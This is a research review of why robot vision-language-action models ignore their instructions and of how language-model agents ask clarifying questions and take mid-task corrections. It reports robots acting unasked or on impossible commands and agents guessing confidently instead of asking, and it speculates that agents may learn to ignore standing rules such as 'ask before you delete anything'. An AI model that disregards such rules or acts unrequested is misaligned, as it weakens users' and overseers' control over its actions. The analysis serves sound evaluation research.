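Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, the lowest average loss a model can reach from images alone is H(A | V), the entropy of the action given the images. With the instruction as well, it is H(A | V, L). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives the difference as the conditional mutual information between the action and the instruction, given the images. With one task per scene, this difference is zero, so a model that never reads the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that does, and learning to read it would not reduce the loss any further.

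This shows only that training doesn't reward the model for reading the instruction. Lian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lack of information prevents the model from learning to depend on the instruction. That doesn't follow, because a model that reads every word would reach the same loss. *APT* (2026) offers a reason why models learn to ignore the instruction. A rule based on the image alone is simpler, and training that starts from a randomly initialised action module is biased towards it. This is plausible, but it describes a tendency, so there may be exceptions.

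Ordinary test scores hide the problem because the tests pair scenes with tasks in the same way as the training data. In RoboCasa, a simulated set of household tasks, Lian and colleagues' model succeeded 44.6% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them. Anyone who saw only the second figure would assume that the robot was following its instructions.

Instructions are less redundant in larger and more varied collections of real demonstrations, but some redundancy remains. On two such collections, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with instructions. The loss without instructions is more than 60% higher, so the instructions provided some useful information, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

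### The swap test

In a swap test, researchers keep the scene the same, ask the robot for a different object that is visible and within reach, and check whether its action changes. They have to record which object the robot goes for as well as whether it succeeds, because a robot may understand the new request but fail to carry it out.

Jiang and colleagues ran this test on four models, two of which also learn to predict video. They used the Object suite and six scenes with real robots.

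| Setting | Model | Went for the object now requested | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In the simulated scenes, the robots probably could have followed the instructions, since their training data included every object. The familiar object also seems to attract them. When Fang and colleagues removed it from scenes where they asked for a different one, three models touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

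Some changes to a task lower a model's success rate more than others. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object, but it failed all 260 attempts when the object stayed the same and the destination changed.

On the Goal suite, robots follow swapped instructions very well. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen. The models completed the new task in 92% and 96% of runs and the original one in at most 0.5%. When the instruction was swapped on the Object suite, a version of the same model went for the original object 96.5% of the time. Jang and colleagues also cite work by Xie and Alanwar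 that found the same contrast in OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 97% of swapped tasks on Goal but ignored the swap on Object.

The information argument predicts this contrast. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the suites differ in other ways and the GR00T versions had different fine-tuning. But it does show that these models can follow language. The same kind of model uses its instruction if it needed the instruction to identify the task in training, and mostly ignores it if the scene was enough.

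### Following the words to the wrong place

When several signals in the training data indicate the same action, the data doesn't determine which one a model will rely on. Developers want a robot to find the named object and go to it. But if each scene has only one task, at least two other rules fit the demonstrations equally well: do whatever goes with the scene, or go to where the named object stood in training.

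*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these rules by changing the request in one test and moving the object in another. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models mostly followed the scene. Three models of the π family did respond to a new request, but they usually went to where the requested object had been in training, even if a different object was now there. This conflicts somewhat with the table above, where π0.5 mostly went for the original object. The two studies may have used different pairs of objects or differently trained versions of the model.

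The researchers then looked for where π0.5 went wrong. In this model, the instruction can affect the arm's movements indirectly, by helping the model locate the named object in the image, or directly. When the object was moved, the unmodified model reached for it in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model uses what it sees, but a learned link between the word and a place usually overrides it. With the object back in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 successful reaches out of 200), which is why the standard test had never revealed the conflict.

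This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe. Jiang and colleagues also trained probes, which identified the requested object almost perfectly from the model's hidden states. But the probes used the hidden states at the words of the instruction itself, where we would expect the object's name to be still present.

### No instruction to stay still

Even on the Goal suite, the instruction controlled which task the robot did, not whether it acted. Jang and colleagues gave six models an empty instruction, 200 times each, and the robot moved every time. Five of the models completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 30.5–94.0% of those runs, depending on the model.

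Jang and colleagues then began each instruction with a warning to stay still unless there was a task, but this stopped none of the robots. In three models the warning increased the number of unrequested tasks, and in a fourth, SmolVLA, it cut success on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The two GR00T versions completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs when told to do impossible things such as "eat the cream cheese".

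The demonstrations begin with a task and end when it is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm is still. The training data therefore contains no case in which the robot should wait. The information argument seems to apply here too, though this is an inference. If the robot always moves in training, there is no uncertainty about whether to move, so no instruction can carry information about it.

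Training GR00T to wait when instructions were missing or unclear helped with those instructions, but didn't teach it to check whether a task was possible. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it again, replacing 15% of the instructions with blanks, vague sentences or random letters and making stillness the correct response to them. The models from three training runs never completed a task when given these kinds of instructions, although in two of the runs the arm often drifted. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the models still completed some task 66–70% of the time.

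### Remedies

Recording several tasks per scene, so that the model needs the instruction to know which one to do, is not always enough to fix the problem, as Hou and Zhao found with π0.5. Fine-tuning on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, but with only one task to learn, the instruction was again redundant, and they attribute the result to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When they added the other 39 original tasks, success on the same five was only 4%.

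The Goal suite shows that models can learn ten tasks in one scene. But in the mixture of 45 tasks, most demonstrations came from the original tasks, and the model had already learned habits for those scenes. Both factors probably hurt performance on the new tasks, though Hou and Zhao's tests don't separate their effects.

In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) added new instructions to existing recordings instead of collecting new demonstrations. A model proposed other instructions the robot could have followed at a given moment, such as turning left towards a door where it had actually turned right. A simpler controller then supplied a short movement to match. The same image therefore appeared in training with several instructions, each paired with its own action. Human judges rated only about 70% of the invented instructions correct, yet adding them roughly doubled success in both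 real-world navigation and handling objects. In the object tasks, the gain appeared only when the scene contained distracting objects. Without them, the image was enough, and the models trained with and without the added instructions performed about equally, as the information argument would suggest.

A few new demonstrations can also help. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one of each and 22 with two of each.

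They also adjusted the model's output at the moment of acting. Their method computes one set of movements from the image alone and another from the image and instruction together, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a(image) + ω · [a(image, instruction) − a(image)].

Setting ω above 1 amplifies the influence the instruction already has on the model, so it can't help when the instruction has none. Combined with two demonstrations of each alternative, this brought success to 30 of 40. In simulation, it raised the share of runs in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%, so the robot still missed it in more than half of runs.

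*LangForce* changes the training objective so that the model's internal plan for acting has to help predict the instruction better than the image alone does. With this change, a real robot choosing among four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. Even so, Lian and colleagues consider collecting ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution.

### How far this applies to language-model agents

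The instructions robots learn from are unusually repetitive. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, and *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) likewise describes this language as much narrower than everyday language. Language-model agents, by contrast, learn from a wide variety of requests. The same folder of code might come with a request to fix a bug, explain a function or delete a file, so a model that ignored the request would do badly in training. These agents are therefore much less likely to ignore the user's task entirely. Consistent with this, gpt-oss-120b nearly always ran the planted solution when its task description told it to.

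The rest of the comparison is inference, because the robot experiments didn't include such agents. The information argument applies to any signal, in a robot or not, that never changes the right action once the rest of the context is known. Parts of an agent's context can be redundant in this sense even when the agent reads its main request carefully.

Unexpected files may be one kind of input that agents learn to ignore. If they almost never affect the next step in expert transcripts, they carry close to zero bits of information about that step, which would make Engländer and colleagues' hypothesis more precise. Agents could also learn to ignore a standing rule such as "ask before you delete anything". If no training task ever gives the agent a reason to delete something, it will behave the same with or without the rule, so training doesn't teach it to take the rule into account.

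If software agents are fine-tuned on tasks that are nearly all of the same type, even the main request could become partly redundant. The closest evidence is from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, which found that models came to rely less on the task description during supervised fine-tuning.

Broad training before fine-tuning gives a language model's habit of following instructions some protection when fine-tuning doesn't reward it, but how much of the protection survives probably depends on how long and how narrow the later training is. The robot models π0.5 and GR00T also started from models trained on language. When Jiang and colleagues compared them before and after fine-tuning, the main patterns in how they represented an instruction had shifted from the object it named to the scene it came with.

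## Users who would answer if the agent asked

Language-model agents can usually ask the user what to do, through a tool that sends a question and adds the reply to the context. The agent gets a reply only if it asks, so it first has to notice that it is missing information. It can miss out on this help by not asking, by asking about the wrong thing, or by not using the answer.

### Questions that fit two answers

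*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 search questions that an agent can't answer reliably without asking the user. For each question, annotators chose an obscure target and a similar but much better-known distractor, then described only what the two have in common. One question asks for a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 mph while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, but the description also fits baseball. The details that distinguish Hornussen, such as its plastic puck and the wooden boards that defenders swing at it, are in a text hidden from the agent.

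GPT-4o simulates a user who can see the hidden text and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", based only on that text. In each of ten rounds, the agent can search the web, ask the user a question or give its final answer. The agent's prompt includes a warning that its first understanding is probably incomplete and an instruction to identify everything that is missing. It also includes a rule against asking the user to confirm a complete answer, so the agent can't ask whether the sport is baseball.

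GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, with 13.73% of its answers correct. When the researchers gave the models the hidden text, which contained the missing details, OpenAI's o3 reached 71.50% and GPT-5 reached 67.88%. But without that text, GPT-5 asked only about 1.3 clarifying questions per task, and GLM-4.5 asked almost none.

The researchers also tested eight of the models with only one source of information available. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

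| Model | Search only | Questions only | Both | Hidden text given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

None of the eight models did worse without search, and GPT-5 nearly doubled its score. When GPT-5 could both search and ask, it used only 4.3 of its ten rounds on average, so a shortage of rounds doesn't explain the difference. The models apparently searched instead of asking, even though searching couldn't settle the question. Similarly, in the solution experiments, agents with a dedicated editing tool were less likely to open a planted file.

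All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025. Over the 15 months that Deng and colleagues tracked, scores on BrowseComp, a test of hard but complete search questions, rose sevenfold, while scores on these incomplete questions stayed between about 6% and 14%.

### Capability and habit

Deng and colleagues tested whether the models couldn't ask useful questions or just didn't, by making them ask a minimum number before answering 50 of the tasks. With 20 rounds available and no minimum, GPT-5 asked 1.9 questions per task and got 20% of the tasks right. When it had to ask at least eight, it asked 9.4 on average and got 40% right.

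GPT-5 could therefore get useful information by asking the user, but it usually didn't ask. Its failure was partly a habit that an instruction or a rule in the scaffold can change. But even its 40% score was far below the 68% it reached with the hidden text. Smaller minimums also did little. GPT-5 scored 24% when it asked roughly four questions per task and 20% when it asked roughly six.

GPT-5 also seems to have asked inefficiently. The annotators rewrote any question that fitted four or more candidates, so someone who knew the remaining candidates, at most three, could tell them apart with two good yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 needed about nine questions to reach 40%, probably because it had never thought of the obscure candidate and so didn't know which detail to ask about. In one failed run, an agent asked four questions and made three searches, all about features of hockey, and then answered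 "ice hockey" with 75% confidence.

Other models gained less from having to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 4–8% to 10–18%. GPT-4o-mini asked more than eleven questions per task and scored 2–6%, no better than when it was free to choose whether to ask. The test has only 50 questions, so two percentage points is a single answer and small differences aren't meaningful.

The yes-or-no format made the task harder than it would be in an ordinary conversation. When the simulated user could reply in full sentences, GPT-5 scored 25.7% without any minimum, up from 13.7%, but most of the gap remained.

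Deng and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by cause. They attributed 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to overconfidence, meaning that it answered after asking little or nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4, they classed 87.8% of failures as cases in which the agent asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate. That description overstates how much the agent asked. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only about 0.7 questions per task, so many of those runs must have contained one question or none.

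### How often agents ask during long tasks

A search question with a hidden twin is an unusual request. Ordinary requests more often lack a detail that the user forgot to mention. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, created such requests by removing details from tasks in three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents call tools from many different services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair code. The procedure had three stages:

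1. A model marked the pieces of information in a request and rated how badly the task would go without each one and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. It rewrote the request with one or two of the important pieces removed.
3. Agents attempted the shortened task several times without being able to ask anyone.

The third stage is the useful addition because it tests which details matter instead of guessing. The researchers called the missing detail critical if every attempt failed. They called the task divergent if some attempts succeeded and results varied, and benign if all succeeded. They discarded requests that had become a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

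In one example, the original request told the agent to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened request named both files and the spreadsheet to create but left out the calculation.

The final set had 285 shortened tasks. A simulated user knew the original request and would supply the missing details if asked. The agents' instructions included the sentence "This task may be missing critical information" and told them to ask about it, which is much more encouragement to ask than most agents get. The table gives pass@3, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

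| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Original task | Detail missing, no user | Detail missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93 | 44 | 65 |
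| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 62 | 34 | 40 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 54 | 29 | 35 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 62 | 32 | 39 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 69 | 32 | 36 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 54 | 32 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88 | 69 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93 | 69 | 73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96 | 79 | 79 |
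| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87 | 73 | 72 |

On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask closed roughly 45–65% of the gap caused by missing details. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers kept only tasks that three of these models had already solved. Those models' 100% on the original tasks is a result of this selection. They would presumably fail some of the tasks on a fresh attempt, which would make the gap smaller and the share closed by asking larger.

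Whether a model asks depends on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its MCP-Atlas runs and 79% of its office runs but only 11% of its coding runs, although all three sets of tasks had missing details and the same kind of user available. Its success rate on the coding tasks didn't improve at all. It may have expected to find the missing details in the code, which would be sensible for some of them.

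Vague wording makes a missing detail harder for an agent to detect. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted a detail from the request, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may detect that a detail is missing but tends to guess confidently at what a vague phrase means.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked more or fewer questions depending on what its prompt said about the user. In 300 MCP-Atlas runs for each version, the prompt ended with a note about the user. The agent asked 266 questions when the note described someone sitting in the session and waiting to answer. It asked 124 when the note described an executive busy with high-stakes work, whom it was supposed to interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong.

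Claude Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat sensible about when to ask. It asked most often when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and least often when the detail was harmless and the user was busy. But it also failed to ask some questions it needed to. Its average score for partial progress was 39% with no user, 65% with the waiting user and 56% with the busy executive. A busy overseer may therefore get fewer interruptions and more wrong guesses, without realizing that the two are connected.

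### What newer models ask about, and when

Models from late 2026 still rarely ask when a user leaves something out of a request for information. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) gave nine models 74 browser tasks, 38 searches for information and 36 actions such as ordering food or sending an email. A second model played users of different ages, education and expertise. These users rewrote each instruction in their own words and could answer up to five questions. For example, a retired person might ask for a nearby gym where the original instruction named three businesses.

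Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. On the rewritten information tasks, which had most of the omitted requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

On the action tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%. Many of these questions were requests for confirmation. Across all models, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first and in 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead.

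Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. They met it in 10 of 33 such cases on the information tasks and 14 of 20 on the action tasks. The 23 failures on the information tasks don't necessarily mean that agents neglected the answers, because agents that received the original instruction met the same requirements only 61% of the time. At that rate, even an agent that used every answer would probably have met only about 20 of the 33.

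The simulated user's answers were also unreliable. According to Li and colleagues, 78% of them added details that weren't in the original task, and 9% conflicted with it. Added details can be harmless, since a real person also has preferences that no checklist contains, but runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed, though an agent that ignored the answer might have passed.

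The same problem affects the study's forced-question test, in which Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the rewritten tasks went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference within the range of chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, the rate fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those 36 runs went from success to failure because the simulated user added a condition, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent followed it.

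This is consistent with the result for GPT-5. Every question in *InteractComp* lacked a detail needed to settle the answer, whereas most users in *PersonaCUABench* stated most of what they wanted, so an agent forced to ask often had nothing to learn. The extra questions also didn't reveal more of the users' requirements. Forcing an agent to ask helps only if it lacks information it needs and can work out what is missing.

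Agents also tend to ask questions at the start and then stop. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 31 planning and scheduling problems from paid consulting projects. A simulated client answered questions about the business at any point but gave no technical advice. Depending on the model, 86.7–98.3% of the questions came before the agent had written any code to solve the problem.

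Some gaps in an agent's knowledge become apparent only when its first solution fails. Agents asked few questions later in their work, but for some models these led to a confirmed fix more often than early questions did. When Hy4 Preview had a complete solution that hadn't yet passed its own checks, about 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with 11–37% across the models for questions asked in the opening stage. The comparison favours late questions, however, because Wang and colleagues counted a fix only if there was a concrete problem to resolve, and an early question about the client's rules usually doesn't involve one. Still, the small number of late questions shows that agents seldom go back to the client when their work runs into trouble.

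### Training a model to ask useful questions

If agents ask too few questions and choose them poorly, rewarding the number of questions would fix only the first problem. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a model to ask questions that matter and that the user can answer. Their system, CLARITI, is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions about incomplete software bug reports. A simulated user answers from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug.

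The obvious reward would be whether the repair works, but that would require a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions. The researchers used four cheaper scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that aren't near-copies of each other or of questions about other reports.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the complete report, as a stand-in for what a user would know.
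- **Relevance:** the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The reward is their average:

r = ¼ · (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

A judge model checks the scores in this order, and a set of questions that falls below the threshold at any stage gets no reward. Otherwise, the model being trained could score well on answerability by asking for information already in the report.

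The relevance weights came from 700 coding attempts with different kinds of information missing. Details of the error, such as the message or where the program crashed, were most strongly associated with success and got a weight of 0.34. A description of what the program should have done got 0.105. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the order isn't firmly established.

| Who asks the questions | Repairs that worked | Questions per report |
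|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| The Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead is a difference of only three of the 250 reports, too few to call it better. Vijayvargiya and colleagues state that CLARITI reaches 88% of the performance achieved with a complete report, but a coding agent that asks no questions already reaches 54%. The recovered share, which a later section explains, is the fairer measure. It is 75% for CLARITI and 69% for GPT-5.

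The main change was in what the model asked about. Questions about error details made up 26.4% of CLARITI's total and 10.2% of GPT-5's. CLARITI could also ask nothing, as it did for one report where GPT-5 asked only for things the user couldn't know.

Taking answerability out of the reward cut successful repairs to 24.4%, and taking out relevance cut them to 32.0%. The researchers conclude that questions a user can't answer do harm by filling the context with useless text. Their scores don't fit this conclusion very well, because the model with only supervised fine-tuning had a higher answerability score than CLARITI but hardly helped the coding agent, perhaps because it asked half as many questions.

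CLARITI asks all its questions before the work begins, so it doesn't address the shortage of later questions in *OR-License*. But it shows that a small model can learn to ask questions well, and very little of that skill came from supervised fine-tuning on example questions.

### Where the user's help is lost

On SWE-Bench Pro, models lost performance mostly because they didn't ask. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same access to a user who could supply missing details. When a critical detail was missing, GPT-5.2 solved none of the tasks without a user and 71% with one, almost matching the 72% it solved with the original requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked on this benchmark, went from 45% without a user to 48% with one, compared with 96% with the original requests.

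On the office tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.2 asked in about three-quarters of the runs with a critical detail missing. Its success rate still rose only from 5% to 17%, compared with 54% on the original tasks. Asking more often would not have closed much of that gap. The agent either asked about the wrong things, failed to use what it learned, or failed at the task for other reasons.

Pu and colleagues used a model to judge every run that contained a question and flag problems with the questions and answers. The ranges below cover the five models, and a run can have several flags.

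| Flag | All runs with a question | Failed runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Question badly put | 45–97% | 50–98% |
| Question about the wrong thing | 35–47% | 53–68% |
| Too few questions | 21–31% | 36–54% |
| Too many questions | 8–38% | 15–46% |
| Answer misunderstood | 8–30% | 13–37% |
| Answer not integrated into the work | 7–15% | 6–41% |

The first row overstates how badly agents asked, because most of its flags were for packing several questions into one message, which is untidy but often gets an answer. The second row is a better measure. Across all runs in which the agent asked a question, the judge flagged the second row's problem about three to six times as often as a failure to integrate the answer, depending on the model. The table leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing, so it understates how often agents asked too little.

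Integration failures are common in some models, however. The judge flagged them in 35% of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs and 41% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It flagged the two Gemini models somewhat more often for asking about the wrong thing, in 53% and 56% of failed runs respectively. Misunderstanding an answer is also a way of failing to use it, so the 7–15% figure underestimates how much goes wrong after the user replies.

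Agents that ask a question seem to use the answer more readily than the solvers in *Feedback Friction* used critiques, perhaps because the answer usually contains the exact file name or number the agent needs.

*PersonaCUABench* checks this with newer models. Li and colleagues looked at the 1,230 runs that scored lower with a rewritten request than with the original. In 17.1%, the agent lost points only on requirements that the user had never mentioned, which a good question might have brought out. In 2.1%, the agent lost points mainly because it never acted on something the user had said. In 59.9%, it acted on what the user had said but got it wrong, and most of the rest ended before the final step, often because the user had asked for a draft. The low figure for ignored requirements is encouraging, but human annotators agreed only modestly with the judge about what counts as acting on a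 requirement.

In *InteractComp*, GPT-5 scored 20% when it could choose whether to ask, 40% when forced to ask and 68% when given the hidden text. Roughly 20 points of the 48-point gap between the first and last scores therefore came from asking too little, and the other 28 from asking badly or not using the answers. The flags in *LHAW* suggest that asking badly accounts for more of those 28 points than not using the answers. Agents therefore appear to lose most of the benefit of asking before the user has told them anything useful.

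## Instructions that arrive or change during a task

Users also send unprompted messages to add a requirement, correct a mistake or drop part of the request. These messages are an overseer's main means of control once an agent is working. In the experiments below, each message reaches the agent's context and states plainly what the user wants, so the agent doesn't have to search or ask for it. The next section covers a case in which the scaffold may lose or delay guidance.

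### Interrupting a web task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five websites, including a map, a shop and a discussion forum. For each task, a model wrote a flawed first request and a later message that put it right. The message could add a missing detail, revise a wrong one or retract a condition the user no longer wanted. The first request and the message together always amounted to the original task. The test had three stages:

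1. The agent carried out the first request to the end, and the researchers counted its actions.
2. They replayed that run up to a set fraction of its length, normally 60%.
3. They inserted the user's message, and the agent continued from there with the website as it had left it.

In one task, the agent was comparing the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It had opened the directions page, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, also in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate both routes before answering.

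The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without the message and then with it, calculated from the paper's counts. Both runs had to satisfy the final request.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
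| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

The messages clearly changed what the agents did, most of all when a message corrected a wrong detail. Opus failed 46% of the revised tasks, but no agent got the complete request at the start, so we can't tell how many of those tasks Opus would have failed even with it.

In the table, each model's success rate with the message is similar for all three kinds of change, and all three versions of a task end in the same request. This suggests that general skill with websites accounts for much of the difference between models. The retraction figures are the least informative because Opus completed 30% of those tasks without the message that the user had dropped a condition. Either the condition often made no difference to the answer, or the agent had ignored it and so didn't need the message.

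Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, and an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did so later. Added requirements changed the average number of actions by less than one, but Haiku wrote 44% more text and Opus 8% more. The largest increases were in runs that failed with or without the message. On tasks that Opus completed both ways, it took about two fewer actions with the message, so it was probably building on its earlier work instead of starting again.

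Opus did better with late messages, completing 47% of the tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues report the opposite for smaller models, but their results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four message positions. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the claim about smaller models is unreliable.

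In a further test, the first request needed up to three changes of mixed kinds. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. The increase is unsurprising, because each message contained information the task needed, but 42% is still below the 52–55% that Opus reached when a single message completed the request. DeepSeek dropped from 26–30% to 21% in the same comparison, while Sonnet and Haiku lost little or nothing. The paper emphasizes DeepSeek's slight decline between the second and third messages, but that decline is one task out of 165.

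### The same information in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, compared models that got a complete request at once with models that got the same information in pieces over several messages. The first piece always stated the general aim, and the later ones only added details. Models still did much worse with the pieces. Laban and colleagues attributed this to models making assumptions too early, relying too much on their own earlier answers and having difficulty keeping track of context.

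When Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. For *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a separate retest with 627 requests, from database queries to summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and 0.193–0.224 for three older or smaller models.

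A model could lose points because it guesses early and sticks to the guess, or because it doesn't take in the later messages properly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues replayed the finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. If early guesses were the main cause, removing them should have restored most of the lost points. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss.

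That small gain combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised function-call scores by 0.223 but lowered code scores by 0.133, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of those outcomes would have changed on any rerun, since the models' answers varied even at temperature 0.

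Early commitment explains many individual failures, especially in function calls, but probably not most of the average loss. Much of the loss remained after an edit that removed the model's own guesses and kept every message from the user. The remaining loss more likely comes from difficulty combining requirements scattered over a conversation. But the edit also removed the model's good work, so it doesn't fully separate the two causes.

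Training can apparently fix most of this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. They trained the student, which saw the request in pieces, to behave more like the teacher, which saw the whole request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The models could already do the tasks, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to do so when the information arrived gradually.

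### Doing an inserted task and returning to the first

Sometimes an overseer wants an agent to do something more urgent and then go back to what it was doing. Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), using simulated robots that had to find a series of targets in a building. When a higher-priority instruction arrived, the robot had to finish finding its current target, carry out the inserted task and then resume the original series. Some runs had two interruptions, and in others a second task interrupted the inserted one.

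Agents failed more often on the inserted task than on returning to the original one. Averaged over three datasets and three patterns of interruption, the baseline system reached 31.3% of the first targets after an interruption and 40.8% of the first targets after resuming. Its success rate over all targets was 37.0%, so returning was no harder than the task as a whole. MTU3D, an existing navigation system, did worse on the inserted task than on the return in all nine combinations of dataset and interruption pattern.

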